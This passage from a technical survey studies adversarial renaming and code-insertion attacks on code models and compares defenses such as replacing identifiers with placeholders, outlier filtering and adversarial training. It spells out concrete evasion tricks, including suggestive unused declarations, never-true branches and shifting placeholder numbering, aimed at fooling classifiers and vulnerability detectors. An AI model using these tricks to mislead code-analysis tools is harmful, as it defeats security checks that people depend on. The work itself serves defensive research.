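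Restoring names is harder when the repair needs one that is not in the list. If the repair adds a new local variable, the model can output `VAR6` and the tool can choose any unused name. But if the repair should call an existing function from another file, such as `check_rate`, the tool can't recover that name, and code with an invented name won't run. The tool could add the project's available functions to the list and give the model their code, also with placeholders, but this makes the input longer. Keeping frequent names in the model's vocabulary helps with common cases, but it can break the guarantee of robustness to renaming.

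The variable-misuse scores are direct evidence about repair, since the network has to point to the right variable as well as the wrong one. But every repair in that test reuses a variable already in the function, so its name can always be restored, and the test doesn't measure how much missing names hurt repair. Restoring the names afterwards also can't help with a bug like the swapped arguments of `setTimeout`, because the names return only after the model has decided whether to change the code.

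## For which tasks does removing names cost little, or even help?

The function below has lost all its names:

```python
def FUNC1(VAR1):
    if VAR1 < 2:
        return VAR1
    return FUNC1(VAR1 - 1) + FUNC1(VAR1 - 2)
```

Anyone who knows the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it, can still see that the function computes them. The names don't affect the answer to "which algorithm is this?" or "what does it return for 6?" (the answer is 8).

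This suggests the hypothesis that removing names lowers accuracy only slightly if what the code does determines the answer and the model sees enough of the code to work it out. What the tax function does isn't enough to summarize it, because the arithmetic doesn't determine that the numbers are prices. The program does determine the type of the function's parameter `prices`, such as whether it is a list, but the evidence is in the code that calls the function, which the model may not see.

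When the hypothesis applies, all alpha-equivalent programs have the same correct answer. The accuracy ceiling that Wang, Meng and colleagues derived then stays at 100%, so any loss of accuracy is due to the model rather than missing information.

### Types that the code reveals

Shen and colleagues tested nearly this hypothesis in a separate Face/Off experiment on type inference. They selected 317 Python variables whose types follow from the surrounding code. For example, a variable that starts out as `{}` must be a dictionary. They deleted type annotations, comments and docstrings, then asked three models to choose each variable's type from 15 labels. The variable had its original name, a placeholder, or a misleading name taken from a variable of a conflicting type. The table shows accuracy in percent.

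| Variable's name | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Placeholder | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Misleading | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

Results differ from those with the original names by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes is statistically significant. The only significant difference is that GPT-4o-mini, surprisingly, did better with misleading names than with placeholders.

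A small loss is still possible. The 95% confidence interval for that one significant difference, 5.4 points, runs from 1.2 to 9.8, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a loss of 3 points. The test was also easy, because only one name changed in each program and most of the variables had simple types, on which the models were often close to perfect. Most of the errors involved dictionaries.

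### Recognizing algorithms

In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether Java methods from open-source projects implement a given algorithm. The seven algorithms include binary search, bubble sort and computing Fibonacci numbers. The test data contain about 1,000 implementations and more than 70,000 other methods. Each model rated every method from 0 to 4, and a rating above a set threshold counted as a yes.

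Precision is the share of yes answers that are right, recall is the share of implementations that the model finds, and F1 combines the two. Each cell gives the score with the original names, then with random ones.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.79 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.77 |

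Removing the names raised F1 for all three models. Neumüller and colleagues write that recall fell by 4 to 5 points for every model, but their table shows a rise of 4 points for Llama. The changes in recall are small either way. Each algorithm counts equally in the averages, and the test data contain only 15 implementations of prime factorization, so missing one of them lowers average recall by almost a point.

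The gain in precision is larger, and Neumüller and colleagues suggest that it arises because the original names were often too general or misleading. For example, a method called `sort` may use an algorithm other than bubble sort. This explanation is plausible given how the dataset was built. Its makers used text patterns for each task to search a large body of code, then had judges label the matches as right or wrong, so many of the wrong ones probably contain the right words. Names might mislead less in a random sample of Java methods.

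The models may also have given lower ratings in general, which would raise precision and reduce recall because the threshold stayed the same. In Face/Off's matching task, models similarly accepted fewer correct descriptions when the code had placeholders. This explanation fits GPT-4o mini and Mixtral, but it can't fully explain the results for Llama, whose precision and recall both rose.

The study also provides evidence that code structure is enough for this task. The researchers tested hand-written patterns that describe an algorithm's syntax tree. A simple one for bubble sort matches two nested loops around an `if` statement that moves an array element. The most detailed set of patterns reached an F1 of 0.74 without any language model, though it covered only six of the seven algorithms. That is higher than any of the three models scored with the original names and the same basic prompt.

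Researchers had classified algorithms without source names well before large language models. *Neural Code Comprehension* (Ben-Nun, Jakobovits and Hoefler, 2018) translated programs into the LLVM compiler's intermediate language, which breaks code into simple steps, and then replaced every identifier with `%ID` and every constant with a symbol for its kind. A line like `%3 = fmul double 2.0, %y` becomes `%ID = fmul double <FLOAT>, %ID`. Its method, inst2vec, learned a vector for each kind of statement from the statements it depends on and those that depend on it. The resulting vocabulary had only 8,565 statements for about 50 million lines of intermediate code.

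A recurrent network that read these vectors set a new record at sorting programs into 104 classes of algorithm, even though `%ID`, like `UNK`, hides which values are the same. Such a classifier can therefore work without names, but the result doesn't show how much names would have helped, because the compiler also removes many other differences between programs.

### Training code2vec without variable names

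Compton and colleagues tested whether hiding variable names during training makes a model better at handling code in general. They trained three versions of code2vec to predict method names from Java code, with the same number of training examples for each. The code kept its original variable names in the first version. In the second, they were replaced with names based on scope and type (such as `local_int_1`), and in the third, with random strings.

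Hiding the names made code2vec worse at predicting method names, the task it was trained on. Its F1 score fell from 0.431 to 0.389 with type-based names and 0.386 with random ones. Compton and colleagues expected this, because the data contain many getters, whose names depend on the field they return. The model trained on original names scored 0.343 on code with random names, so training on random names avoided about half of the loss.

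They then used the three models to produce vectors for seven other tasks, without training code2vec any further. For each Java class they combined the vectors of its methods, for instance by averaging, and gave the result to a simple linear classifier. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − accuracy by chance) / (1 − accuracy by chance)

With two equally common classes, an accuracy of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

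| Task | Original names | Type-based names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-processing or web code | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.991 |
| Kind of algorithm | 0.699 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Duplicate files | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.926 |
| Duplicate functions | 0.645 | 0.634 | 0.657 |
| Files with bugs | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.285 |
| Type of malware | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.449 |
| Author | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.200 |

The largest gains are in the first two tasks, where the answer depends on what the code does. The code kept the names of called methods, so the models could still recognize calls to an image-processing library. For duplicate files, random names were slightly worse than the original ones, perhaps because a copied file usually keeps its identifier names and is easier to spot with them.

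Two of the other rows provide little evidence about the effect of removing names. The malware code was decompiled, and the decompiler had not recovered all the variable names, so there were fewer to remove. In bug detection, all three models did poorly. Code2vec gives similar vectors to code that does similar things, and a sorting method with a bug is very similar to one without.

Author attribution is the exception, and random names lowered kappa by almost a quarter. The hypothesis predicts this because the 13 programmers in the data solved the same set of practice problems, so what a solution does can't reveal who wrote it. Compton and colleagues call author attribution an "anti-task" because code2vec learns to give similar vectors to code that does the same thing, whoever wrote it.

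Random names were significantly better than type-based names in three tasks, and significantly worse in none of the tasks where the researchers expected the vectors to work. Their explanation is that a network can still learn misleading patterns from type-based names such as `param_string_1`. Code2vec replaces random names with `UNK`, so it has to rely on called methods, constants and structure instead.

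The result shows only that these tasks hardly depended on the bindings, which `UNK` hides, or that code2vec used them poorly, so it is not a good reason to prefer random names in general. By contrast, Chirkova and Troshin's variable-misuse network could not find and fix any bugs without the bindings.

The reported p-values, some below one in a billion, also make the gains look more certain than they are. The algorithm dataset has only 182 files, and the image-or-web dataset has 305. The researchers got their many measurements by repeatedly splitting these same files, which can't show whether the gains would hold for other code.

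### Completing a function

Code completion had the smallest losses of Face/Off's four main tasks. Shen and colleagues gave the models the first line of a HumanEval function and the beginning of its body, without the problem description, then ran tests on the completed function. The table shows the percentage of functions that passed.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Similar | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
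| GPT-3.5 | 66.93 | 65.35 | 61.42 | 55.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.20 | 58.26 | 52.28 | 40.94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 89.37 | 83.07 | 57.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 83.85 | 76.38 | 73.22 |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 3 points higher on HumanEval with placeholders than with the original names. The researchers used only some of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the rise amounts to about five problems at most and could be chance. All four models did better with placeholders than with similar names, which is harder to dismiss. Shen and colleagues suggest that a similar name may give the model a slightly wrong association, while `var0` gives it none, but they didn't test this separately.

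At first sight the small losses support the hypothesis, since the operations and constants at the start of the function are still there. But the start of a function often doesn't determine the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the function begins like this:

```python
def func0(para0: list[float]) -> float:
    var0 = sum(para0) / len(para0)
```

GPT-3.5 correctly went on to compute the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the numbers from their mean. The same two lines could also begin a calculation of the variance or the standard deviation. The paper's illustration includes a sample input and output, enough to tell which was intended, but according to the text, the models didn't receive the tests. If they didn't, the most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 had encountered the problem before. Shen and colleagues themselves mention that the models may be familiar with the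 benchmark. The completion results therefore support the hypothesis less strongly than the type experiment does.

In the same example, when the function was given the misleading name `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 ignored the mean it had been given and wrote code to count even and odd numbers.

### Predicting what a program returns

The evidence is mixed on how removing names affects execution prediction, in which a model reads a program and an input and has to give the output. This should be the safest task, because no consistent renaming can change that output. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* cites one earlier study in which models that fill in hidden pieces of code did well after renaming, and another in which similar edits made output predictions unstable.

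Le and colleagues also tested execution prediction, using the same four ways of renaming as in their summarization tests. They kept only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each five times. Each cell gives the percentage of correct outputs on ClassEval, then on LiveCodeBench. The last row is the average of the four models.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Misleading | Unrelated field | Lookalike strings |
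|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6 / 82.9 | 70.2 / 75.5 | 71.1 / 82.3 | 75.1 / 72.1 | 74.7 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 / 99.3 | 86.4 / 94.5 | 83.7 / 93.8 | 88.2 / 89.7 | 87.3 / 88.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 / 99.3 | 85.5 / 98.6 | 88.8 / 97.2 | 89.8 / 98.6 | 69.3 / 91.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 / 80.2 | 83.4 / 65.3 | 80.8 / 75.5 | 79.9 / 63.9 | 72.0 / 56.4 |
| Average | 85.1 / 90.4 | 81.4 / 83.5 | 81.1 / 87.2 | 83.3 / 81.1 | 75.8 / 76.3 |

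Replacing names with placeholders lowers scores by about 4 points on ClassEval and 7 on LiveCodeBench. One ClassEval program accounts for 2.7 points, so small differences there mean little, but the losses on LiveCodeBench are too large and consistent to ignore. The hypothesis as stated is therefore too simple for these models.

The results on LiveCodeBench don't fit the explanation that the models relied on the meaning of names. If the models had guessed outputs from what the names suggest, misleading names should have done the most harm, as they did in summarization and search, but they did the least. The short variable names in LiveCodeBench also had little meaning to lose.

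Le and colleagues favor memorization as the explanation, in which a familiar name helps a model recall a program and its output from its training data, and renaming breaks the link. To test this, they made new inputs with different correct outputs and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalike strings and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3.

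This is good evidence that names can trigger memorized answers, but poor evidence that reduced recall caused most of the drop in accuracy. Misleading names reduced GPT-4o's repetition of old answers more than lookalike strings did, but they lowered its accuracy by less than a point, while lookalike strings lowered it by 14. Llama's results show the same mismatch. DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old output on LiveCodeBench, yet it also lost 7 points with lookalike strings. However, repeating an old answer is only the crudest sign of memory, and the check didn't include placeholders.

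How unfamiliar the text is explains more of the pattern. To trace a program, a model has to tell the variables apart and remember the current value of each, which is presumably hardest when the names are long strings of nearly identical characters. Misleading names are ordinary words that are easy to tell apart. On LiveCodeBench, the average loss roughly increases with how odd the code looks, from 3 points with misleading names to 7 with placeholders, 9 with medical and other unrelated terms, and 14 with lookalike strings. The ClassEval results don't follow this order, except that lookalike strings are again the worst.

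Testing a model on tasks it has never seen can separate memory from the other causes. *ALIAS* (2026) does this for TLA+, a language for specifying how a system should behave. Renaming lowered the correctness of a Qwen model's specifications by 4.9 points on unseen tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 8.4. On tasks the models had seen in training, renaming also removed about half of the likelihood advantage gained from that training. Renaming can therefore hurt with or without memorization, so a drop alone doesn't prove memorization. The same caution applies to *RepoReasoner* (2026), which reports that every model tested predicted outputs less well on rewritten code. It attributes this partly to memorization, but the rewriting changed more than the names.

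Any of these causes could disappear in a better model. Spiess and colleagues found that irrelevant variable names lowered accuracy by an average of only about 4% on the short programs they tested, and Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

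## How does removing names compare with other defenses, and which attacks does it leave open?

Defenses that leave names in the code preserve more of a model's accuracy on ordinary programs, but some renamings may still fool the model. Replacing names with placeholders protects against every consistent renaming, but not against other changes that leave a program's behavior the same.

### Defenses compared on code2vec

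Yefet and colleagues tested several defenses on code2vec against their own gradient attack, which renames one variable per method:

- Hiding names at test time. The model learns from ordinary code, and a filter replaces every variable name with `UNK` before the model makes a prediction.
- Hiding names in training too, so that the model learns to do without them.
- Outlier detection. A filter looks for the one variable name that fits worst with the rest of the method and replaces only that name with `UNK`.
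- Adversarial training. Every training example counts twice, once unchanged and once with a variable renamed by a single step of the attack. This makes training about three times slower.
- Adversarial fine-tuning. The model trains normally, then makes one pass through the renamed examples alone.
- A smaller vocabulary. The model knows only 10,000 names and reads all others as `UNK`.

The table shows F1 without an attack, then the percentage of correct predictions that stayed correct when an attacker tried to cause any wrong answer. The attacker either renamed a variable or added an unused one.

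| Defense | F1, no attack | Survived renaming | Survived an added variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.00 | 22.83 |
| Names hidden at test time | 79.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Names hidden in training too | 90.40 | 100 | 100 |
| Outlier detection | 97.92 | 74.35 | 96.73 |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80 | 99.33 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59 | 31.07 |
| Smaller vocabulary | 92.66 | 6.56 | 31.13 |

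Hiding names in training as well as at test time raises F1 by 10 points and keeps the same guarantee. Shrinking the vocabulary hardly helps, because the attacker can still choose from the 10,000 remaining names. Adversarial fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on both measures.

The outlier filter uses the vectors that code2vec has learned for names and constants. For each variable z, it computes

d(z) = ‖ average vector of the other names and constants − vector of z ‖

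and masks the variable with the largest d if that distance exceeds a threshold. Yefet and colleagues chose a threshold of 2.7 on separate validation data. A lower one would stop more attacks but also mask more names that were harmless and useful.

Yefet and colleagues consider outlier detection and adversarial training the best compromises, but their experiment overstates the accuracy lost by hiding names. The F1 scores cover only methods that the original model had named correctly, so that model scores 100 without a defense. A model without names can lose points on these methods but can't gain any for methods that only it names correctly. Suppose the original model names 60% of all methods correctly. Getting a tenth of those wrong would lower accuracy over the whole test by 6 points, and any newly correct answers would reduce the loss further. Yefet and colleagues also left out methods without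 local variables or parameters, where hiding variable names doesn't reduce accuracy. In Compton and colleagues' unfiltered test, training on random names also lowered code2vec's score by about a tenth, which was only 4.5 points.

The experiment also favors outlier detection because the attacker knows the model but not the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could consider only names with a distance below 2.7. Renaming two variables might also work, since the filter masks at most one. The 74.35% for outlier detection may therefore be too high, whereas the 100% for hidden names holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defense.

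Even without such an attacker, the filter stops some targeted attacks much better than others. When the attacker wanted the model to predict `mergeFrom`, the filter raised the share of attacks that failed from 10.39% to 99.98%. When the attacker wanted `load`, the filter raised that share only from 55.65% to 60.27%, compared with 88.29% for adversarial training.

We can roughly estimate each method's robust accuracy by treating its F1 as accuracy and multiplying it by the share of predictions that survive renaming. The estimate is 90% with names hidden in training, 73% with outlier detection and 65% with adversarial training. The defenses that keep names score higher on ordinary code but much lower on code renamed to fool the model.

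### Subtracting the influence of names

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, try to keep the useful information in names while removing their misleading effect. In their example, a model correctly predicts the name `sort` for a sorting function, but predicts `open` when the variable `arr` is renamed to `f`. This may be because `f` often stands for a file in functions called `open`.

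Their method, CREAM, runs one network on three versions of the code: the whole program, the program without its identifiers, and the identifiers alone. Each run gives every possible answer a score, which we can call z_all, z_code and z_names. The network trains on the average of the three scores, and also on z_code and z_names separately, so z_names comes to reflect the answer that the names suggest by themselves. For a new program, CREAM subtracts part of that score:

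final score = z_code + z_all + (1 − α) · z_names

Gao and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning, because z_names estimates what the model would predict from the names alone. α controls how much to subtract, and they set it between 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the data.

Suppose the scores for the renamed sorting function are as follows:

| Answer | z_code | z_all | z_names | Final score, α = 0 | Final score, α = 0.8 |
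|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sort` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| `open` | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.6 |

The subtraction changes the answer from `open` back to `sort`. But z_all also depends on the names, and CREAM doesn't subtract anything from it. If another name raised z_all for `open` from 2 to 4, the model would answer `open` even with α = 1. CREAM therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to renaming. Only z_code is independent of the names, and using it alone would be another way of removing them.

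Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on ordinary code and on code in which they had replaced each identifier with a random one from the same dataset. They scored function naming by F1, averaged over six programming languages, and the other tasks by accuracy. These are the results for CodeBERT, first without CREAM and then with it.

| Task | Original names | Random replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Function naming | 40.81 / 40.49 | 17.91 / 26.08 |
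| Defect detection | 63.47 / 64.05 | 57.24 / 62.01 |
| Identify the problem a program solves | 97.96 / 98.28 | 95.76 / 97.56 |

CREAM barely reduces accuracy on ordinary code and recovers most of the accuracy lost to renaming in the last two tasks. It also helps against attackers who search for harmful names. With CREAM, the success rate of ALERT, the renaming attack used by Duan and colleagues, fell from 54% to 25% in defect detection and from 46% to 21% in the last task.

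The results are weaker for function naming, where CodeBERT with CREAM still loses more than a third of its score after renaming. In the same study, placeholders lowered F1 by 13% in Java and 30% in Python. If placeholders caused the same percentage losses in the three function-naming models that Gao and colleagues tested, each model would still score higher than it did with CREAM on renamed code. The difference is largest in Python, where CodeBERT would score about 26 with placeholders but scored 7 with CREAM.

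Much of CREAM's benefit may come from training on three inputs and combining their scores, rather than from the subtraction. On renamed PHP code, CodeBERT scored 23.43 without CREAM, 31.26 with the three inputs but no subtraction (α = 0), and 35.80 with the full method, so nearly two thirds of the gain came without the subtraction. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary combination of several models might also help, but they did not test this.

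### Placeholders in front of a trained classifier

A developer with a working model may want to add a renaming tool in front of it without retraining from scratch. This could reduce accuracy more than retraining would, since hiding names only at test time lowered code2vec's F1 twice as much as hiding them in training too.

Gonçalves (2025) tests a more careful version in the master's thesis *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*. He starts from a LLaMA 3.2 model with 1.23 billion parameters that earlier work had fine-tuned to find vulnerable C and C++ functions in code without informative names. He fine-tunes it further on functions altered with new function names, generic names for half of the variables, inserted dead code, swapped operators and `while` loops in place of `for` loops. Finally, he adds a tool, SCoPE2, that replaces all function and variable names with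 placeholders before the model processes the code.

| Model | Test code | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further fine-tuning | Placeholders, no other changes | 66 | 66 |
| Before further fine-tuning | Altered | 60 | 59 |
| After further fine-tuning | Altered | 65 | 65 |
| After further fine-tuning, with SCoPE2 | Placeholders | 64 | 63 |

Adding SCoPE2 lowered F1 by 2 points and accuracy by 1. The test set has about 1,000 functions, so one point of accuracy is about ten functions, and chance could explain the whole difference. If the loss is real, a plausible cause is that the last round of training mixed original and generic names, while SCoPE2 gives the model only generic ones.

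The experiment can't show how much protection the placeholders add. Placeholders block attacks that search for the most harmful names, but Gonçalves tested only a fixed set of changes, applied to every function. He also warns that the final system may have become more sensitive to changes other than renaming. The extra computation is small. SCoPE2 took 6 seconds on four processor cores to rename the functions and variables and remove the comments in 1,000 functions.

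### Adding code and words

Yefet and colleagues found that adding the line `int introsorter = 0;` to several Java methods made code2vec predict the name `sort` with 100% confidence, even though the line doesn't change what the methods do. One of these methods searches a list for an object, and code2vec had previously predicted `indexOf` for it. Most such additions worked only on the method the attacker had designed them for.

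With names hidden, the line becomes `int UNK = 0;` and no longer suggests sorting. This explains the 100% in the last column of the code2vec table. But the attack searched only over names for the added variable, and always put the same kind of declaration at the end of the method. Hiding names doesn't remove the added declaration, and a different statement inserted elsewhere might well change the prediction.

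An attacker can also put suggestive words in places that a renaming tool does not change. For example, if an attacker adds `note = "sort the array"` to a Python function, the line becomes `VAR4 = "sort the array"` after anonymization. An unused import adds a library name, which also stays unchanged.

A tool can remove an obviously unused variable before it numbers the others, and this would catch both `introsorter` and `note`. But no tool can recognize all code that never runs, because the problem is undecidable in general. An attacker could add these lines to the tax function just before its `return`:

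```python
if len(prices) * (len(prices) + 1) % 2 == 1:
    total = "sort the array"
```

The condition is never true, because one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. A tool that can't detect this has to keep both lines. The variable `total` is in use, so removing unused variables doesn't help.

### How one declaration shifts the placeholders

An added declaration can also change the placeholders of other variables. If someone adds `spare = 0` at the start of the tax function's body, numbering by first appearance gives

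```python
def VAR1(VAR2, VAR3):
    VAR4 = 0                 # spare
    VAR5 = 0                 # total, previously VAR4
    for VAR6 in VAR2:        # price, previously VAR5
        VAR5 = VAR5 + VAR6
    return round(VAR5 * (1 + VAR3), 2)
```

This changes six of the original eleven placeholders. If `spare` came before the function in the same file, all eleven would change. Swapping two independent declarations also changes placeholders, because their variables exchange numbers.

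Other schemes limit how many labels change. The table shows how many of the eleven change when `spare = 0` comes just before or just after `total = 0`.

| Scheme | Just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance | 6 | 2 |
| Frequency, most frequent first | 0 | 0 |
| De Bruijn indices | 2 | 5 |
| Distance to previous use | 2 | 3 |

De Bruijn indices count the declarations between a variable's use and its declaration, so they change whenever `spare` is declared between the two. Distances to the previous use change similarly, but only for the next use of each variable, because the count restarts at each use.

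Numbering by frequency seems to work well when `spare` occurs only once, because it gets the last number. But an attacker who knows the scheme can easily defeat it by using `spare` five times, which makes it the most frequent variable and changes all eleven labels.

Random numbers from a large pool don't shift either, but using them loses the exact guarantee. Networks that are invariant by construction have no numbers to shift. In the Symbol-Invariant Transformer, for example, `spare` would get its own stream, and the existing streams would gain only the line `OTHER = 0`. The network still processes that line, so its answer may change.

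The effect of a shifted number depends on the model. A network trained on many programs in which `VAR4` played different roles may hardly react to the shift. Chirkova and Troshin's comparison of numbering by appearance and by frequency didn't include added declarations.

### How much the remaining changes matter

Strike, a recent attack by Duan and colleagues, gives an idea of how much an attacker can achieve without renaming. It first uses a language model to insert harmless lines, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements, and then renames identifiers. The researchers also ran it with only one of these two stages. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three tasks: comparing programs, detecting vulnerabilities and summarizing code.

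| Model | Both stages | Renaming only | Structural changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 76.95 | 63.04 | 28.89 |
| CodeGPT | 65.86 | 53.23 | 29.31 |
| CodeT5 | 64.74 | 48.38 | 37.52 |

Blocking the renaming stage cuts the attack success rate by more than half for CodeBERT and CodeGPT, and by about two fifths for CodeT5, but roughly 30% or more of attacks still succeed.

These models could still read the names, so the last column is only a rough guide to what would happen with placeholders. Its figures could be too high, because the inserted lines may contain new names that influence the model, and placeholders would remove those names. They could also be too low, because a model trained without names has to rely more on the structure of the code, which these changes alter.

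### Combining placeholders with adversarial training

The malware detector described earlier combined normalization with adversarial training. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, give the general form of this design, which normalizes changes that an attacker can undo and uses adversarial training against the rest. If C is the normalizer, A(C(P)) the program after an attack on its normalized form, y the correct label and ℓ the loss, the developer looks for the model f that achieves

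min_f max_A Σ ℓ(f, A(C(P)), y)

where the sum runs over the training programs. The attacker A may use only the changes that C doesn't handle. With placeholders for the names, the search during training can then concentrate on inserted, rewritten and reordered statements, and doesn't have to try out thousands of names for each variable.

A normalizer can also handle some structural changes. Wang and colleagues' normalizer for authorship attribution turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop, splits conditions joined by "and" or "or" into separate `if` statements, and removes unused variables and functions. They left out function inlining, which replaces a call with the body of the called function, because other files in a large project may still need that function.

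Some of the normalizer's other rules would be risky in a bug detector. For instance, it replaces smaller integer types with `long long`, the largest standard one. This makes little difference for identifying a program's author, but it can hide a bug in which a number grows too large for its type.

The order of normalization and attack also matters. In the formula, the attack changes a program that the tool has already normalized, but in use, the attacker changes the program before the tool normalizes it. When the tool numbers variables by order of appearance, the two orders can produce different texts. Training might insert a new variable into the normalized tax function as `VAR6` and leave the other numbers unchanged. If an attacker inserts the same variable before the tool runs, it becomes `VAR4`, and `total` and `price` become `VAR5` and `VAR6`. The developer should therefore normalize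 each training program again after changing it, so that the model learns from the shifted numbers that will occur in use.

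## What happens when large language models and coding agents are given code without names?

Most of the defenses so far protect small, single-task models that developers can retrain on code with placeholders. Large language models have learned from huge amounts of code with ordinary names, and the developers who use them can rarely retrain them, so the placeholders appear only at test time. For code2vec, hiding names only at test time lowered F1 twice as much as hiding them in both training and testing.

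As in program repair, a tool also has to restore the removed names in whatever the model writes, including any misleading ones. If an attacker has renamed the tax function `validate_password`, the user will read the odd but correct statement that `validate_password` adds up a list.

Removing names also makes it harder for coding agents to find relevant code. An agent is a language model that works on a whole repository, a project's collection of files. It searches, reads and edits the files, runs tests, and uses the results to decide what to do next. If a user reports that receipts leave out the tax, the agent may first search for "tax" and find `tax_rate`. After anonymization, the same search can match only comments, strings and external names.

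Numbering the placeholders is also harder across many files. If every file starts again at `VAR1`, a search for `VAR1` matches nearly all of them. If the numbers run through the whole repository, the tool has to process the files in an order that doesn't depend on names. Alphabetical order fails in Java, where a public class normally has to be in a file of the same name, so renaming a class can move its file and change the numbering. Sorting the files by their anonymized contents would mostly solve this, but it can't order files that become identical. The tool should also keep its numbering fixed while the agent works, or adding a variable could change the numbers in code the agent has already read.

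### Telling or training a model to ignore names

A simpler idea is to leave the names in the code and teach the model to rely on them less. Shen and colleagues tried this on the summarization task in Face/Off with two additions to the prompt, separately and together. One was a set of examples that paired renamed code with correct summaries. The other warned the model that someone might have changed the names and told it to replace them with placeholders before summarizing.

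Scores on code with its original names changed little, and several scores on misleadingly named code improved. But with GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, misleadingly named code scored lower than code with placeholders, even with the best prompt. A renaming tool would have done better, because it turns the misleading version of a function into exactly the placeholder version. A model that has to do the renaming itself still reads the misleading names, so they can influence its answer.

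Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on code with original names, code with placeholders, or an equal mix of the two. Each cell gives the ROUGE-L score on code with original names, placeholders and misleading names.

| Model | Trained on original names | Trained on placeholders | Trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 19.50 / 13.75 / 9.84 | 18.49 / 15.83 / 13.83 | 19.31 / 15.91 / 10.37 |
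| CodeT5 | 22.64 / 16.75 / 11.69 | 20.85 / 19.24 / 14.95 | 22.68 / 19.28 / 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 22.22 / 13.63 / 12.31 | 20.73 / 17.87 / 15.95 | 21.34 / 17.81 / 13.17 |

Training on placeholders recovered 36% to 49% of the points the models had lost on code with placeholders, but lowered their scores on ordinary code by 5% to 8%. Training on a mix of placeholder and ordinary code recovered about as much and lowered scores on ordinary code by at most 4%. On code with misleading names, however, the mix closed only 5% to 9% of the gap, compared with 30% to 41% for training on placeholders alone, presumably because a model trained on both kinds of code still relies on names when they are present.

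This weakness wouldn't matter if a tool removed the names before the model read the code. CodeBERT trained on the mix would then also score 15.91 on the misleadingly named functions, instead of 10.37. The mix looks like the better training data for a developer who plans to use placeholders, since the same model also works almost normally on code with trustworthy names.

Newer models have replaced all the models in these two experiments, and the fine-tuned ones are tiny by current standards. The results show that a short round of fine-tuning can recover a good part of the loss in a small model, but they don't show how much it would recover in a large one.

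### Coding agents on rewritten repositories

*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested two coding agents on repositories whose code had been rewritten without changing its behavior. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex, running GPT-5.1-codex. They attempted each of 25 tasks from two Java projects ten times per version of the code. One version had new names for classes, methods and variables, a second also had rewritten loops and conditions, and a third had all these changes plus reordered methods.

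The tool kept many names that outside code might rely on, such as public fields and framework-managed classes, but still renamed about 900 identifiers per task. GPT-5 mini then updated each task description to use the new names.

The table shows the average change from the original code. The success score is the percentage of a task's tests that pass after the agent's edit.

| Agent | Version | Success score, points | Searches | Lines read |
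|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | New names | +2.6 | +1.9% | +7.7% |
| Claude Code | All changes | +2.1 | +14.6% | +15.7% |
| Codex | New names | −0.3 | +4.9% | −0.3% |
| Codex | All changes | +0.1 | +13.5% | +14.3% |

None of the average changes in success is statistically significant. In a test that compares only how the versions rank, Claude Code even did better on the fully rewritten code than on the original. Drăgoi suggests that unfamiliar code makes the agents explore more and rely less on memory. The only significant change in searching or reading is that Claude Code read more lines, and that result comes from just 13 tasks.

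The agents' results varied so much from run to run that a small loss could have gone unnoticed. When an agent repeated a task on the same code, the standard deviation of its score was 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. An equivalence test confirmed that scores stayed within 2.5 points of the original scores on 19 of 25 tasks for Claude Code and 13 of 24 for Codex. Results for the other tasks were inconclusive.

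The score may also hide failures, because it includes tests that passed before the agent changed anything. If only 5 of a task's 200 tests check the new behavior, an agent that fails those 5 and passes the rest scores 97.5%.

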